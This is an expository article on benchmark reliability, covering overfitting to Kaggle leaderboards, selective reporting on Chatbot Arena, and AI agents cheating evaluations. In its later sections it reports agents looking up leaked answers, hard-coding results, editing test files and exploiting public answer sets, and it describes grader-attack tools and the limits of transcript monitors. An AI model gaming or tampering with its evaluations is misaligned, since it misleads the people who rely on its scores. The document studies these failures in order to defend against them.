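In a contest for agents, the organiser could use the public practice problems as the training data for the reusable holdout. This would work only if the hidden problems were about as hard as the public ones. If the organiser had made them harder or different in kind, almost every entry would need a correction and the budget would soon run out.

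### What happened in real contests

*A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning* (Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, 2019) looked for adaptive overfitting in 120 Kaggle contests, each with at least 1,000 entries. Entrants could tune their entries to the public scores, but nobody saw the private scores until the end. If tuning had inflated the public scores, they should have been higher than the private ones.

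The clearest results come from 34 contests that Kaggle scored by simple accuracy. In most of these, the average gap between public and private accuracy was within 2 points, and public accuracy was about as likely to be the lower of the two as the higher. One contest received 35,247 entries without a noticeable gap. Five contests had larger gaps, but each had an obvious defect. In one, the organisers had not split the data at random. The others had very little data, such as a public set of 90 items or recordings from only seven people.

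Roelofs and colleagues also checked the top 10% of entries, where tuning should have had the most effect. In a contest on predicting insurance purchases, these entries' public scores were about one point too high. Using a statistical test, the researchers found more large gaps across the contests than random splitting would produce. These gaps were most common among the top entries and least common among teams' first entries. Mild overfitting would produce this pattern, but in tests with over 100,000 items even a tiny gap can be statistically significant. As a rough guide, Roelofs and colleagues suggest at least 10,000 test items.

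They also question whether limiting reuse of a test makes results more reliable. Their data can't settle this because the contests already had safeguards. Kaggle limited the number of entries, and private scores decided the prizes, so nobody could win money by gaming the public leaderboard. Neither safeguard applies when a company quotes a benchmark score at a model launch.

The other major study of 2019 examined tests that researchers had reused for almost ten years without a private leaderboard. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) made new versions of ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two standard image recognition tests. For ImageNet, they collected 10,000 pictures uploaded to Flickr, the original source, around the same time as the originals. They then paid workers to check the labels under the original instructions. For CIFAR-10, they used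 2,000 pictures from the larger collection that the original had come from.

Every model did worse on the new pictures, by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10. The pattern across models suggests a cause other than overfitting. Later models came from more years of tuning on the old test, so overfitting should have made them lose the most, but they lost slightly less. AlexNet, an early model, fell from 56.5% to 44.0% on ImageNet, while the best model fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Each extra point of accuracy on the old test corresponded to about 1.1 points on the new ImageNet test and 1.7 on the new CIFAR-10 test, and the ranking of the models hardly changed.

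Recht and colleagues concluded that the new pictures were slightly harder. When they used only the easiest candidates, the models almost recovered their original accuracy. The Kaggle study supports their view that reusing the test was not the main cause of the drop, because random splits make the two halves equally hard and the gap mostly disappears. But the drop on ImageNet was about as large as five years of progress in the field, and it seems to have come from small differences in how people selected the pictures. The old test therefore ranked models reliably but did not reliably predict their accuracy on new pictures.

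### Why entrants overfitted so little

Large test sets are part of the explanation. Bertran and colleagues also review several others that researchers have proposed:

- **Similar entries.** Competing models make many of the same mistakes, so a thousand entries may amount to far fewer distinct attempts.
- **Many possible answers.** A random guess about one of 1,000 kinds of object is rarely right, so its score reveals less than a yes/no guess would.
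- **Ordinary working habits.** People tend to build on their latest results, and don't combine every score they have ever received in the way the majority-vote attack does.
- **Short descriptions.** A successful method usually consists of a few familiar choices, which is why it could fit into the 32-token messages described earlier.

Blum and Hardt add that anyone who uses a leaderboard only to check for clear improvements is in effect running the Ladder on themselves.

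It is less clear that these reasons apply to automated agents, which already submit entries. *CoMind* (2025) describes a system that entered eight live Kaggle contests. Agents built on the same few language models may well produce similar entries. Experiments by Bertran and colleagues also support the explanation about short descriptions. Their agents ran for up to several hundred rounds with ordinary numerical scores, and on all eight datasets the results stayed close to those on untouched data.

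Bertran and colleagues also tried a stricter version of the Ladder, which told an agent only whether its latest model had beaten its previous best. These agents did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better, so the Ladder may not hold entrants back much. With 5,000 items and a limit of 50 entries, it guaranteed an error of at most about 2.4 points after the first improvement and at most 4.7 after the seventh. On the five datasets where the researchers could calculate such guarantees, the actual gaps were between 0 and 1.9 points.

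Other results are less reassuring. *What Do Evolutionary Coding Agents Evolve?* (2026) studies agents that repeatedly rewrite a program and keep the highest-scoring versions. Two of the four systems overfitted on at least 30% of the AtCoder programming contest problems they attempted, meaning that their public scores rose while their hidden scores fell. On one problem, one system gained 1,606 rating points on the hidden tests and another lost 1,610, though both had improved their public scores. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which examines older programs that choose a model's settings automatically, found no such overfitting in about 60% of runs.

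*AIRA_2* (2026) cites an experiment on agents that built models for old Kaggle contests. Each agent chose its final entry by its score on validation data, which it had also used to guide its search. Choosing by the hidden test score instead would have raised the share of entries that won medals by 9 to 13 percentage points. Some of this difference comes from luck rather than overfitting, because choosing by the test score also favours entries that happened to do well on that test.

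Test size probably explains some of the disagreement. Bertran and colleagues used at least 5,000 validation items for each dataset, while agent benchmarks typically have a few hundred problems. Working habits also give less protection against overfitting when agents compete, because a builder can program an agent to use every score it receives. A study summarised in *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) found that agents sometimes copy the public answers when they can see them. Agents can also overfit when they see only their scores.

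A team with two agents could use the majority-vote attack on tasks such as bug repair to decide which agent handles which problem, even though nobody can reverse a failed repair to get a successful one. Suppose there are 100 hidden problems. Both agents solve the same 30, each solves another 20 that the other can't, and neither solves the last 30. Each agent alone scores 50%.

The team submits a program that assigns each problem to one of the agents using a random-looking calculation on the problem's text. The team changes the calculation for each entry, then, as before, reverses the assignments that score below 50% and takes a majority vote. After 40 entries, the combined program would solve about 61 of these 100 problems but only about half of any new ones. Running the code offline would not prevent this, because the team never needs to see a problem. Random variation between runs would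 slow the attack, but the best defence is to score the final entries on problems that have never been used for feedback.

### Leaks in the hidden data

Hiding the answers doesn't help if the data gives them away in some other form. Sculley and colleagues, most of them Kaggle staff, describe several cases from more than a decade of contests:

- **File timestamps.** In a contest to find signs of alien technology in radio signals, the organisers processed the files in order of their answers and forgot to reset the timestamps. Entrants could predict the answers from the time on each file.
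- **Number precision.** In the same contest, the organisers inserted artificial "alien" signals into real recordings. They carefully matched the averages and spread, but the code for the artificial signals used 16-bit numbers while the recordings used 32-bit ones. The tiny rounding differences were enough to tell them apart.
- **Shared random seeds.** In a contest on predicting how fast AI programs run, the organisers shuffled two groups of data with the same seed, the number that determines a computer's "random" order. Teams improved their scores by applying the order of one group to the other.
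- **A published paper.** A research paper about the data for an earthquake contest included summary statistics and a graph. A few teams found it and used it to their advantage.

The private leaderboard can't expose most leaks of this kind. If timestamps reveal the answers in both parts of the test set, an entry that uses them will do equally well on both. The meta-analysis of 120 contests compared public scores with private ones, so it couldn't expose such leaks either. Its reassuring result applies only to tuning entries to public scores. A contest whose public and private scores match may still have rewarded entries for using a leak instead of the skill it was meant to test.

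Code competitions prevent some of these exploits, because entrants can't study the test files at leisure. But a program can still use timestamps or number precision while it runs, if the training data has the same defect. Running offline also doesn't help when entrants have collected the answers beforehand and stored them in their program. Slashdot's *Data Science Community Rocked by Pet Adoption Contest Cheating Scandal* reports that Kaggle disqualified the winners of a $10,000 pet adoption contest after discovering that they had scraped test data from the website it came from and disguised it.

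Sculley and colleagues argue that open contests have an advantage here, because thousands of teams examine the same data and quickly find and share its defects. This seems right for accidental leaks, which many people can notice independently. It is less convincing when one team has a private source of answers and reason to keep quiet. An organiser can check for some leaks before the contest opens, for instance by training a simple model to predict the answers from only file names, sizes, dates and order. If it does better than chance, there is a leak. The equivalent check for an agent contest is to search the test environment for old versions of the code, which is where some models found the fixes for SWE-bench Pro.

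Once a contest is over, its data is also a poor test for new models. Sculley and colleagues report that every major language model they have tested contains detailed knowledge of standard Kaggle test sets. *CoMind* points out that MLE-bench, which tests agents on 75 past Kaggle contests, may take its test items from the original public training data, so models may have been trained on them. When *KompeteAI* (2025) submitted several agents' work to Kaggle itself, the agents won medals less often than their MLE-bench results had suggested. On a set of more recent contests, none won a medal.

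## Chatbot Arena: testing many versions and publishing the best

Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks language models by popular vote, has let companies test many unreleased versions of a model, look at the ratings and release whichever did best. Kaggle, by contrast, makes teams choose their final entries before they see the private scores. Visitors to Chatbot Arena keep asking new questions, so memorised answers explain little of the distortion in its rankings. This makes the site an unusually clear example of selective reporting.

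### How votes become a rating

A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one or declares a tie. The site then reveals the names. Only votes cast before that point count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. (The site, which began as a research project at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023, is now called Arena.)

Ranking models by the share of votes they win would favour those that happened to face weak opponents. Arena instead uses the Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to rank players from the results of their matches. Each model has a rating *R*, and the chance that model *i* beats model *j* is

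1 / (1 + 10^((*R*ⱼ − *R*ᵢ)/400)).

Arena's software finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. A model with a 100-point lead should win about 64% of the time, and one with a 10-point lead about 51%.

### What companies tested in private

*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons, covering 243 models from 42 providers. Most of the researchers worked at Cohere, which makes competing models and had already asked the organisers why one of them appeared so rarely.

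Arena left private tests out of the data it published. To find them, the researchers collected 5,864 comparisons from the site between January and March 2025 and asked the models who had trained them. They attributed 27 private variants to Meta, 10 to Google and 7 to Amazon, and found none from academic labs. A separate leaderboard for images had another 16 from Meta. These counts are approximate because a model can be wrong about who made it. Meta's total was probably higher than usual because the company was about to launch Llama 4.

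Meta's launch announcement, quoted by a reader of Zvi Mowshowitz's blog, advertised a rating of 1417 for an "experimental chat version" of Llama 4 Maverick. People could not download that version. Arena then published more than 2,000 of that version's comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that they contained long, heavily formatted answers with frequent emoticons. The version Meta released came 32nd, according to a post quoted in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*.

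In a statement reproduced by Willison (2025), Arena said Meta should have made it clearer that the experimental model was "customized". But the rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, as heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out, and Meta had put "Experimental" in the name. The main problem was that Meta advertised one model's rating and released a different model.

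### How much luck adds to the best rating

Even if Meta's 27 variants had all been equally good, their ratings would have differed, because each rating was based on a limited number of votes. Singh and colleagues calculate that after *n* votes against evenly matched opponents, a rating has a standard error (the typical size of its chance error) of about 347/√*n* points, or 6.3 points after 3,000 votes.

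Any one rating has only a 2.3% chance of being more than two standard errors too high. But the chance that at least one of 27 ratings is that high is

1 − 0.9772²⁷ ≈ 46%.

To find the average error of the top rating, let Φ(*z*) be the chance that one rating is less than *z* standard errors too high. The chance that all *N* ratings are below that level is Φ(*z*)^*N*, so the top one is too high by an average of

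∫ *z* d[Φ(*z*)^*N*]

standard errors. For 27 variants this comes to 2.0, or about 13 points.

| Equally good variants | Average excess of the top rating, in standard errors | In points, after 1,000 votes each | In points, after 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
| 5 | 1.16 | 13 | 7 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

If Arena rates the chosen variant again using only new votes, the average excess falls to zero, because luck in the old votes doesn't carry over to the new ones. If Arena combines the new votes with the old ones, the excess shrinks but doesn't disappear. With 3,000 old votes and 2,000 new ones, three-fifths of the excess remains, or about 8 points. With 27,000 new votes, about 1 point remains.

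Variants usually differ in quality, so the top one tends to be better than the others as well as luckier. Suppose the true ratings of the 27 variants have a standard deviation of 20 points. The measured ratings then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 6.3²), or 21 points, and the top one is on average 42 points above the mean. About 38 of those points reflect real quality, and only the other 4 are luck that new votes would remove.

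Singh and colleagues also tried this on Chatbot Arena itself. They entered two identical copies of Cohere's Aya-Vision-8B, which received ratings of 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of the larger Aya-Vision-32B received 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

### Unequal access to the questions

Private testing also gives companies data. A company that ran its model on its own servers received every question Arena sent to the model, while providers whose models ran elsewhere often had to rely on public data or request a 20% sample. Singh and colleagues estimate that Google received 19.2% of the data and OpenAI 20.4%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. A single model from Google or OpenAI appeared in up to about 34% of a day's sampled comparisons, compared with at most 3.3% for a model from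 Reka, a small startup.

Old questions are useful for training because many are asked again. In 197,217 conversations with Cohere's models, removing duplicates cut the number of questions by about 20% in an average month. About 7% of the questions from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January, so Arena has some contamination, though it is limited.

To estimate how much Arena data helps a model, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, changing only the share of Arena conversations in the training data (0%, 30% or 70%). They tested the copies on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 questions taken from Arena. GPT-4o compared each answer with one from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

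| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on ArenaHard | Accuracy on MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, did not improve, and Singh and colleagues take this as a sign of overfitting to Arena. That conclusion seems too strong, because practice at open-ended conversation could make a model more useful to many people without teaching it any facts. A different test of conversation would have been a better check.

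### Arena's reply

Arena disputed most of these findings. It estimated that private testing adds about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes, and said that this gain fades as new votes arrive. The two sides nearly agree on how many points luck alone adds. For the same case with identical variants, Singh and colleagues get 17.7 points from an approximation that gives somewhat high values, and the table above gives 14.

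Singh and colleagues and Arena disagree mainly about variants that differ in quality. In one simulation by Singh and colleagues, testing 20 of these variants raised the best rating by about 50 points. Arena objects in its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, that this mixes luck with real differences, and that helping companies find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. This objection is good if the company releases the variant it tested, because most of the gain is then real. But a company with 27 tries can still outrank one that has slightly better models and only one try. The gain is also real only in the sense that Arena's voters like the answers, as they did with the experimental Maverick.

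Arena replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlap, which is true. With margins of about 20 points either way, two identical models would typically differ by about 12 points, so a gap of 17 is unremarkable. A company that could publish the higher score would still benefit from the gap.

Arena also denied favouring large companies. It said that any provider could test as many variants as capacity allowed, and that it had tested nine for Cohere since January 2025, more than for OpenAI or xAI. Singh and colleagues explain that Cohere entered private variants for their experiment and had never done so before. Arena added that its policy had been public since March 2024. LMArena's *Chatbot Arena Policy* described anonymous tests of unreleased models, but in its reply Arena promised to state explicitly that companies may test several variants, which suggests that the old wording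 had not made this clear.

Arena also objected that open models made up 40.9% of the data, not 8.8%, because the lower figure left out open-weight models such as Llama. The published paper lists open-weight models separately, and the two groups together come to 38.6%. Arena also pointed out that the training experiment used ArenaHard, a benchmark scored by an AI judge, and no human votes. ArenaHard's rankings normally match Arena's closely, but that may not hold for models trained on Arena data, so the experiment can't show how many rating points such training would add.

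Arena said that the shares are unequal because it shows the best models more often, to give visitors a better experience, and because large companies often have several of those models.

### What changed, and what companies can still do

A month after the paper, LMArena (2025) published a policy that explicitly allowed companies to test several variants. If more than 10 models had been tested in parallel, a score would be "provisional" until it had 2,000 new votes. LMArena also promised a public list of retired models, after Singh and colleagues had found that 205 of the 243 models had almost stopped appearing while only 47 were officially retired. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* records further changes. In July 2025, Arena strengthened its filter for repeats of the most common questions, which now removes about 10% of votes. Since September 2025, it has marked the score of any model tested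 anonymously before release as "preliminary" until enough new votes arrive.

Arena's policy of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still lets companies test several variants under codenames, withdraw them early and receive the results privately. But if a model is already public, nobody can stop the testing once it begins, and Arena publishes the score. A company that wants a model ranked shortly before its general release must confirm in writing that the tested and released versions are identical, and Arena removes the model if they differ. This rule addresses the substitution in the Llama 4 case.

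A later version, Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, keeps these rules. Neither version specifies how many new votes are enough or whether Arena then drops the old ones. Arena has dropped old votes at least once, in July 2026, when it recalculated Claude Fable 5's scores on four leaderboards using only votes from July 1 onwards.

Singh and colleagues asked Arena to publish every private score permanently and to cap the number of variants, suggesting a limit of three at a time. Arena has done neither, so readers still can't tell how many attempts preceded a rating. It now shows a range of possible ranks for each model, but bases the range on margins of error that don't account for private selection.

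Arena also has a growing business selling evaluations to the companies it ranks, which gives it a reason to keep private testing attractive to them. *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Arena's paid evaluations for AI developers and other businesses had reached $100 million in annualised revenue by June 2026.

### Registration, publication and re-scoring

A competition for agents can avoid much of this by making teams register their entries before scoring. Each team would submit the exact model, harness and settings, and say which entry counts for the prize. The organiser can record a digital fingerprint of any files so that nobody can swap them unnoticed. For a model that runs on its owner's servers, the organiser has to rely on written confirmation and repeat tests instead. Teams could still try many versions on their own problems and enter the best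 one, but this wouldn't inflate the official score, because luck on those problems doesn't carry over to the hidden ones.

The organiser should also publish every entry it scores, including any that a team later withdraws. *TabArena* (2025), a benchmark for programs that make predictions from tables of data, publishes all attempts to join its leaderboard. If a company does not want to reveal an unreleased model, the organiser can list it under a codename, as long as it names the company and gives the number of attempts. Cruz and Aji propose that the organiser produce the results centrally, with a breakdown by task, and they expect that having an official result to cite would encourage teams to take part.

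Finally, the organiser can re-score the finalists on fresh problems. Suppose 27 agents can each solve half of all problems of a certain kind. On a test of 100 problems, the standard error is 5 percentage points, so the best agent will score about 60%. The organiser then gives the top five another 400 problems and ranks them on those alone. Each agent's expected score is now 50%, with a standard error of 2.5 points.

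The winner's score will still be about 53%, because the organiser has again picked the best of five. *SOTA or Luck?* (2026) calls this the winner's curse and notes that it affects private benchmarks too. The effect makes little difference to who deserves the prize, but anyone who wants to know the winner's true success rate should test it again on problems that weren't used to choose it.

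## Agents that find the answers or fool the grader

Re-scoring finalists on fresh problems removes the luck from their scores, but an agent can cheat on those problems too. A model that only answers a fixed list of questions has little chance to cheat, because it can't reach the answer key or scoring program. An agent that repairs a login page, however, can search files, run programs and perhaps browse the web, and the organiser may then run the tests in the same environment.

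An agent can get credit for the repair without making it in three ways:

- It looks up the answer, for instance in a newer version of the program that already contains the fix.
- It satisfies the checks without doing the task, for instance by handling only the exact inputs that the tests try.
- It tampers with the scoring, for instance by changing the tests or the record of their results.

Looking up the answer is leakage that happens during the test, while satisfying weak checks and tampering with the scoring are both grader exploitation.

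The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), where Hamin and Edelman work, searched its own evaluations for all three. CAISI's *Background* to the findings counts any solution the evaluator did not intend as cheating, whether or not the agent broke a stated rule. This definition is sensible for judging a score, because the measurement is wrong either way, but it is a poor basis for disqualifying a team, which can only follow the rules the organiser has announced.

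### Looking up the answer

Cybench is a set of 40 puzzles from past hacking contests, in which the agent must find a secret string. Contestants have published walkthroughs of many of the puzzles. When CAISI reviewed its old logs, it found that GPT-5 had used online solutions to solve puzzles in three cases and o3 had in one. It found no such successes by the other models. It also found that some agents had read a secret string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file, which cutting off the internet would not have prevented.

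In *Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues (2025) ran agents 21,730 times, using nine models and nine benchmarks. They used a language model to search 1,634 logs from three of the benchmarks for shortcuts and other problems, then checked a sample of its findings by hand. On AssistantBench, which tests web research, agents found the official answer eight times, either in a research paper or in a copy of the test on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data.

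Search-time contamination occurs when an agent retrieves a test's questions or answers from the live web while taking the test. CAISI cites an experiment by Scale AI in which blocking Hugging Face lowered performance by about 15%. That figure seems to apply only to questions whose answers agents had found there.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, measured the problem on six medical tests. They recorded the searches and page visits of Tongyi Deep Research, an agent from Alibaba, and looked for three kinds of leak:

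- a search that returned links to sites likely to host the test
- a page that contained the question but not the answer
- a page that contained both.

A language model classified pages by whether they gave the answer away. On the test with human-labelled cases, it detected 83% of the leaked answers and had no false positives. The table shows how often the agent found an answer and how much web access helped.

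| Test | Questions | Agent found the answer online | Accuracy without web search | Accuracy with web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA | 2,089 | 24.3% | 72.5% | 87.3% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 544 | 7.7% | 92.0% | 94.9% |
| Medbullets | 298 | 3.0% | 73.2% | 76.2% |
| MedQA | 1,273 | 2.7% | 89.0% | 91.3% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, medical questions | 149 | 2.0% | 15.4% | 24.8% |
| MedXpertQA | 2,450 | 0.9% | 28.5% | 40.6% |

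Web search raised every score, but leaked answers explain only part of the gain. On MedXpertQA, accuracy rose by 12 points although the agent found the answers to fewer than 1% of the questions, so most of that gain probably came from ordinary research. On MedMCQA, the agent got 95% of the leaked questions right and 85% of the others. If it had done no better on the leaked questions than on the others, its overall score would have been about 2.5 points lower. The leaks may have raised the score by more than that, since an agent is likely to search longest on questions it finds hard.

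Wang, Zhang and colleagues estimate from the Humanity's Last Exam questions that contamination inflates scores by up to 4%. This figure appears to be the agent's overall accuracy minus its accuracy on questions where no suspicious link turned up. It is weak evidence, because the agent found the full answer to only three of the 149 questions, which could have added at most 2 points to its score.

Frequent leaks don't always change a score much. Gemini Deep Research visited pages with both the question and the answer for 60 of 100 MedQA questions. It scored 97% without web search, which left little room to improve, and 99% with it.

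Leaked answers matter much more when an agent could not have solved the problem otherwise. *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (Shao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 494 successful runs on Frontier Science, a set of research problems. In 67% of them, the agent's score depended on a shortcut, usually copying the solution from the problem's source paper. In a hand-labelled subset, runs that closely matched the source paper scored 0.85 on average, compared with 0.40 for the rest.

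### Satisfying the checks without doing the task

In CVE-Bench, an agent must break into a server through one particular known flaw, but the grader checks only whether the server ends up in a certain state. In CAISI's logs for 15 of these tasks, at least five models produced that state without using the flaw. Kapoor and colleagues found that several agents on two science benchmarks had hard-coded plausible-looking results to pass the tests.

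*Chasing the Public Score* (Chen, Lau and colleagues, 2026) studied what agents do when a user cares mainly about a score. Its benchmark, AgentPressureBench, has 34 machine-learning tasks, mostly adapted from Kaggle contests. The agent's folder contains training data and a public evaluation set with answers, while a private set stays hidden. After each of up to 30 rounds, a simulated user reports the public score and asks for a better one.

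The researchers ran 13 models three times on each of 34 tasks, for a total of 1,326 runs. In 403 of these (30%), the agent exploited the public answers to raise its score, usually by copying them into its predictions or training on them. This happened on every task and with 12 of the 13 models. The GPT models did it in 61% of their runs and the Claude models in 27%. In a smaller pilot study, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 reached 100% on the public set in all ten runs but averaged about 81% on the private set.

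Models that did better on the private sets also tended to exploit the public ones more, with a rank correlation of 0.77 after five rounds and 0.72 after 30. When the user applied stronger pressure, the first exploit came earlier, on average at round 4 instead of about round 20.

These rates are a poor guide to how often agents cheat in ordinary contests, because the researchers left the answers in the folder and kept asking for a higher score. Some of the behaviour is also not clearly cheating, since training on every labelled example is common practice before a final entry, although it makes the public score meaningless.

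Visible checks can also mislead when nobody cheats. *AgentSWE* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) asked coding agents to build other agents, such as one that translates scientific papers. In ten of the tasks, the coding agent starts with an empty folder, a written specification and two example cases that it can use to test its work as it goes. The researchers then freeze the finished agent and run it on six hidden cases. In 11 of the 50 runs, the finished agent scored at least 90 out of 100 on the examples, but these 11 agents averaged 9.9 on the hidden cases.

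Only one of the 11 had the examples hard-coded. The hidden cases also test requirements that appear in the specification but not in the examples, so they are probably harder as well as new. More than half of the hidden-case attempts that the researchers traced across all 50 runs failed basic validity checks, mostly because the agent crashed or ran out of time. Overfitting therefore can't explain the whole gap between 90 and 9.9.

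Another five tasks measure overfitting more fairly, because their examples and hidden cases come from the same pool. In each, the coding agent has to improve an agent that already works. Scores rose by an average of 13.1 points on the examples and 1.8 on the hidden cases. DeepSeek-V4-Pro tuned one agent to recognise the kinds of task it had seen, which raised the example score by 59.4 points and lowered the hidden score by 15.1.

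### Tampering with the scoring

CAISI found that attempts to cheat were much more common than successes. On SWE-bench Verified, all five models it examined edited test files at least once, but the edits had no effect because the grader restores the files before running them. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, had earlier found models trying, often successfully, to change tests or scoring code and exploit other loopholes. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into an outside company's systems.

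To find out how much cheating benchmarks would allow, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, built BenchJack, a coding agent that attacks them in three stages:

1. It maps the places where the grader handles files or output that the tested agent controls.
2. It searches for eight kinds of flaw, such as answers within the agent's reach or a grader that trusts results produced in the agent's environment.
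3. It writes an attack and runs it through the benchmark's normal procedure, using only information and actions that a tested agent would have.

BenchJack attacked ten well-known benchmarks, including SWE-bench Verified, SWE-bench Pro and WebArena, and got nearly perfect scores on nine of them without solving any problems. It also reported 219 flaws, most of which affected either one problem or the whole benchmark. The number of flaws is a poor measure of risk because one flaw in the shared scoring system can expose every problem.

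These attacks are possible, but that doesn't mean agents usually use them. Shao and colleagues searched 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks for shortcuts that had affected scores. Apart from Frontier Science, the share of logs with such shortcuts was high only on AutoLab, another research benchmark, at 24 of 36. It was below 22% on all the others, and zero on several. Even these lower figures may overstate the problem, because for five benchmarks the researchers had selected logs that already looked suspicious.

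A wrong score may also be the organiser's fault. Shao and colleagues describe a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. Kapoor and colleagues discarded their results from one customer-service harness because its worked examples included real test problems. *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards* (2026) later identified three more errors in the Holistic Agent Leaderboard. The leaderboard's maintainers confirmed and disclosed them within five weeks. An organiser who sees an implausible score should check the scoring system before accusing the team.

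### Keeping the answers and the grader out of reach

The most direct defence against tampering is to score the work outside the agent's environment. AgentSWE keeps the hidden cases and scoring rules out of the coding agent's folder. The researchers check that nobody has changed the finished agent, then run it in a separate environment.

This separation is hard to add later. When Wang, Li and colleagues had another coding agent repair the benchmarks, the repairs blocked almost all of the original attacks. But when BenchJack then searched for new attacks, its success rate fell by more than half on only four benchmarks. Repairs worked poorly where the agent and grader shared an environment, because the attacker could usually find another exploit.

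Separation is also incomplete when the agent submits a program. The grader has to run it to test it, so the organiser needs to keep the program away from both the answer key and the record of results. Even perfect separation doesn't help if the tests are weak or the agent has already found the answer online.

The usual way to stop agents from looking up answers is to block internet access, as Kaggle does in its code competitions. According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, CAISI now runs coding tests fully offline, but in cybersecurity tests it lets agents install software and visit a short list of approved websites. It had found that agents mostly used the internet to install software, and sometimes to read documentation. Blocking these uses could make an agent look less capable than it would be in practice.

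Filtering is unreliable because answers can appear on so many sites. Blocking Hugging Face still leaves forums, exam-preparation websites and research papers accessible. Approved sources can also leak answers. Valyu Deep Research, which appears to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found none of the answers to the 100 MedQA questions, but its leakage rate was 78% on PubMedQA, a test built from PubMed articles.

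Another option is to replace the live web with a fixed collection of pages that the organiser can inspect. *UniACE* (2026) does this for BrowseComp, a test of web research. Some of the original pages no longer worked, so it used agents based on Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5 to search for replacements. A fixed collection gives every agent the same material and makes results repeatable. However, this one may favour the two models that helped assemble it, and no fixed collection can test how well an agent copes with a changing web.

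Hidden tests can catch code that works only on the visible cases. If the public test for the login page tries an empty password, a hidden one might try a password of only spaces. *SWE-bench Science* (2026) keeps a second group of tests outside the agent's workspace and reports public and private scores separately. A large gap between the two is a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that the agent cheated, because an honest but incomplete solution can produce the same gap, as AgentSWE shows. Hidden tests also can't detect a copied solution, because a correct fix passes every valid test regardless of where it came from.

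### Reviewing transcripts

A transcript is the log of an agent's run, including its instructions, comments and actions. The UK's AI Security Institute, in *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, reports that it increasingly studies transcripts as well as pass rates. CAISI had too many to read by hand, so it used language models to search them, as it explains in *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025):

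1. Each reviewing model receives the transcript, the original score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat, with examples of what does and does not count.
2. It reports any suspected cheating, with a reason, the relevant messages and a confidence level from 1 to 10.
3. The system combines the verdicts of three reviewing models and flags cases with an average confidence of at least 5.
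4. People check the flagged cases in which cheating appears to have succeeded.

Telling the reviewing models the intended solution made them much more reliable, especially on hacking puzzles, where a legitimate solution can look like cheating. CAISI initially had these models flag cases too readily, because people can dismiss a false alarm but never see a case that the models miss.

Shao and colleagues tested a similar system, HackDetect, on 53 Frontier Science transcripts that people had labelled. It caught 29 of the 38 runs in which the agent had copied from a source, and wrongly flagged two of the 12 in which the agent had worked out the answer itself. This is accurate enough to choose transcripts for people to read, but not to disqualify a team automatically.

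Some shortcuts are hard to recognise even with the full transcript. Shao and colleagues constructed a test case in which the submitted code exploited a regularity in how the benchmark generated its data. This raised the score from 0.018 to 0.639, but the code looked like an ordinary solution. Organisers also may not get a full transcript, because commercial research agents often return only a summary and a list of sources, without showing what they searched for or read along the way.

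Transcripts also contain the test problems, so an organiser can't publish them all without revealing the problems. CAISI suggests releasing transcripts for a representative subset and describing how the rest were reviewed. It has since worked with the UK institute and other evaluators on joint guidance for building review tools, described in *Analyzing Transcripts from AI Agent Evaluations*.

### Clear rules and trial attacks

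CAISI reviewed its instructions to agents and found that some had been too vague and others too strict. On CVE-Bench, it had told agents to use only the information provided, although a human researcher would normally download and study the software's source code. The new rules allow agents to do the same but forbid looking up an existing attack. They also make clear that an attempt fails if the agent produces the required effect without using the specified flaw.

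In an experiment by Chen and colleagues, telling agents not to exploit the public answers cut the share of exploitative runs from 100% to 8.3%. But such a rule, if unenforced, puts the agents that follow it at a disadvantage, so CAISI recommends discarding or failing runs that break the rules.

Instructions to the agent are probably less effective in an open competition, because the entrants write the harness and can tell the agent to ignore them. The organiser also needs rules for the teams that state which sources are allowed, what counts as tampering, who decides and how a team can appeal. The rules must also cover what happens when an agent breaks a rule without its builders' knowledge. Removing the points from that run seems fair, while disqualifying the team would require evidence that the builders intended or ignored the cheating.

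Organisers can find many loopholes before launch by attacking their own graders. Wang, Li and colleagues provide BenchJack and a 30-question checklist for this. They ran three rounds of attack and repair on the four benchmarks where the first repairs had worked best. The share of problems open to attack fell from nearly all to below 10% on each, and to zero on WebArena and OSWorld, which tests agents on desktop software.

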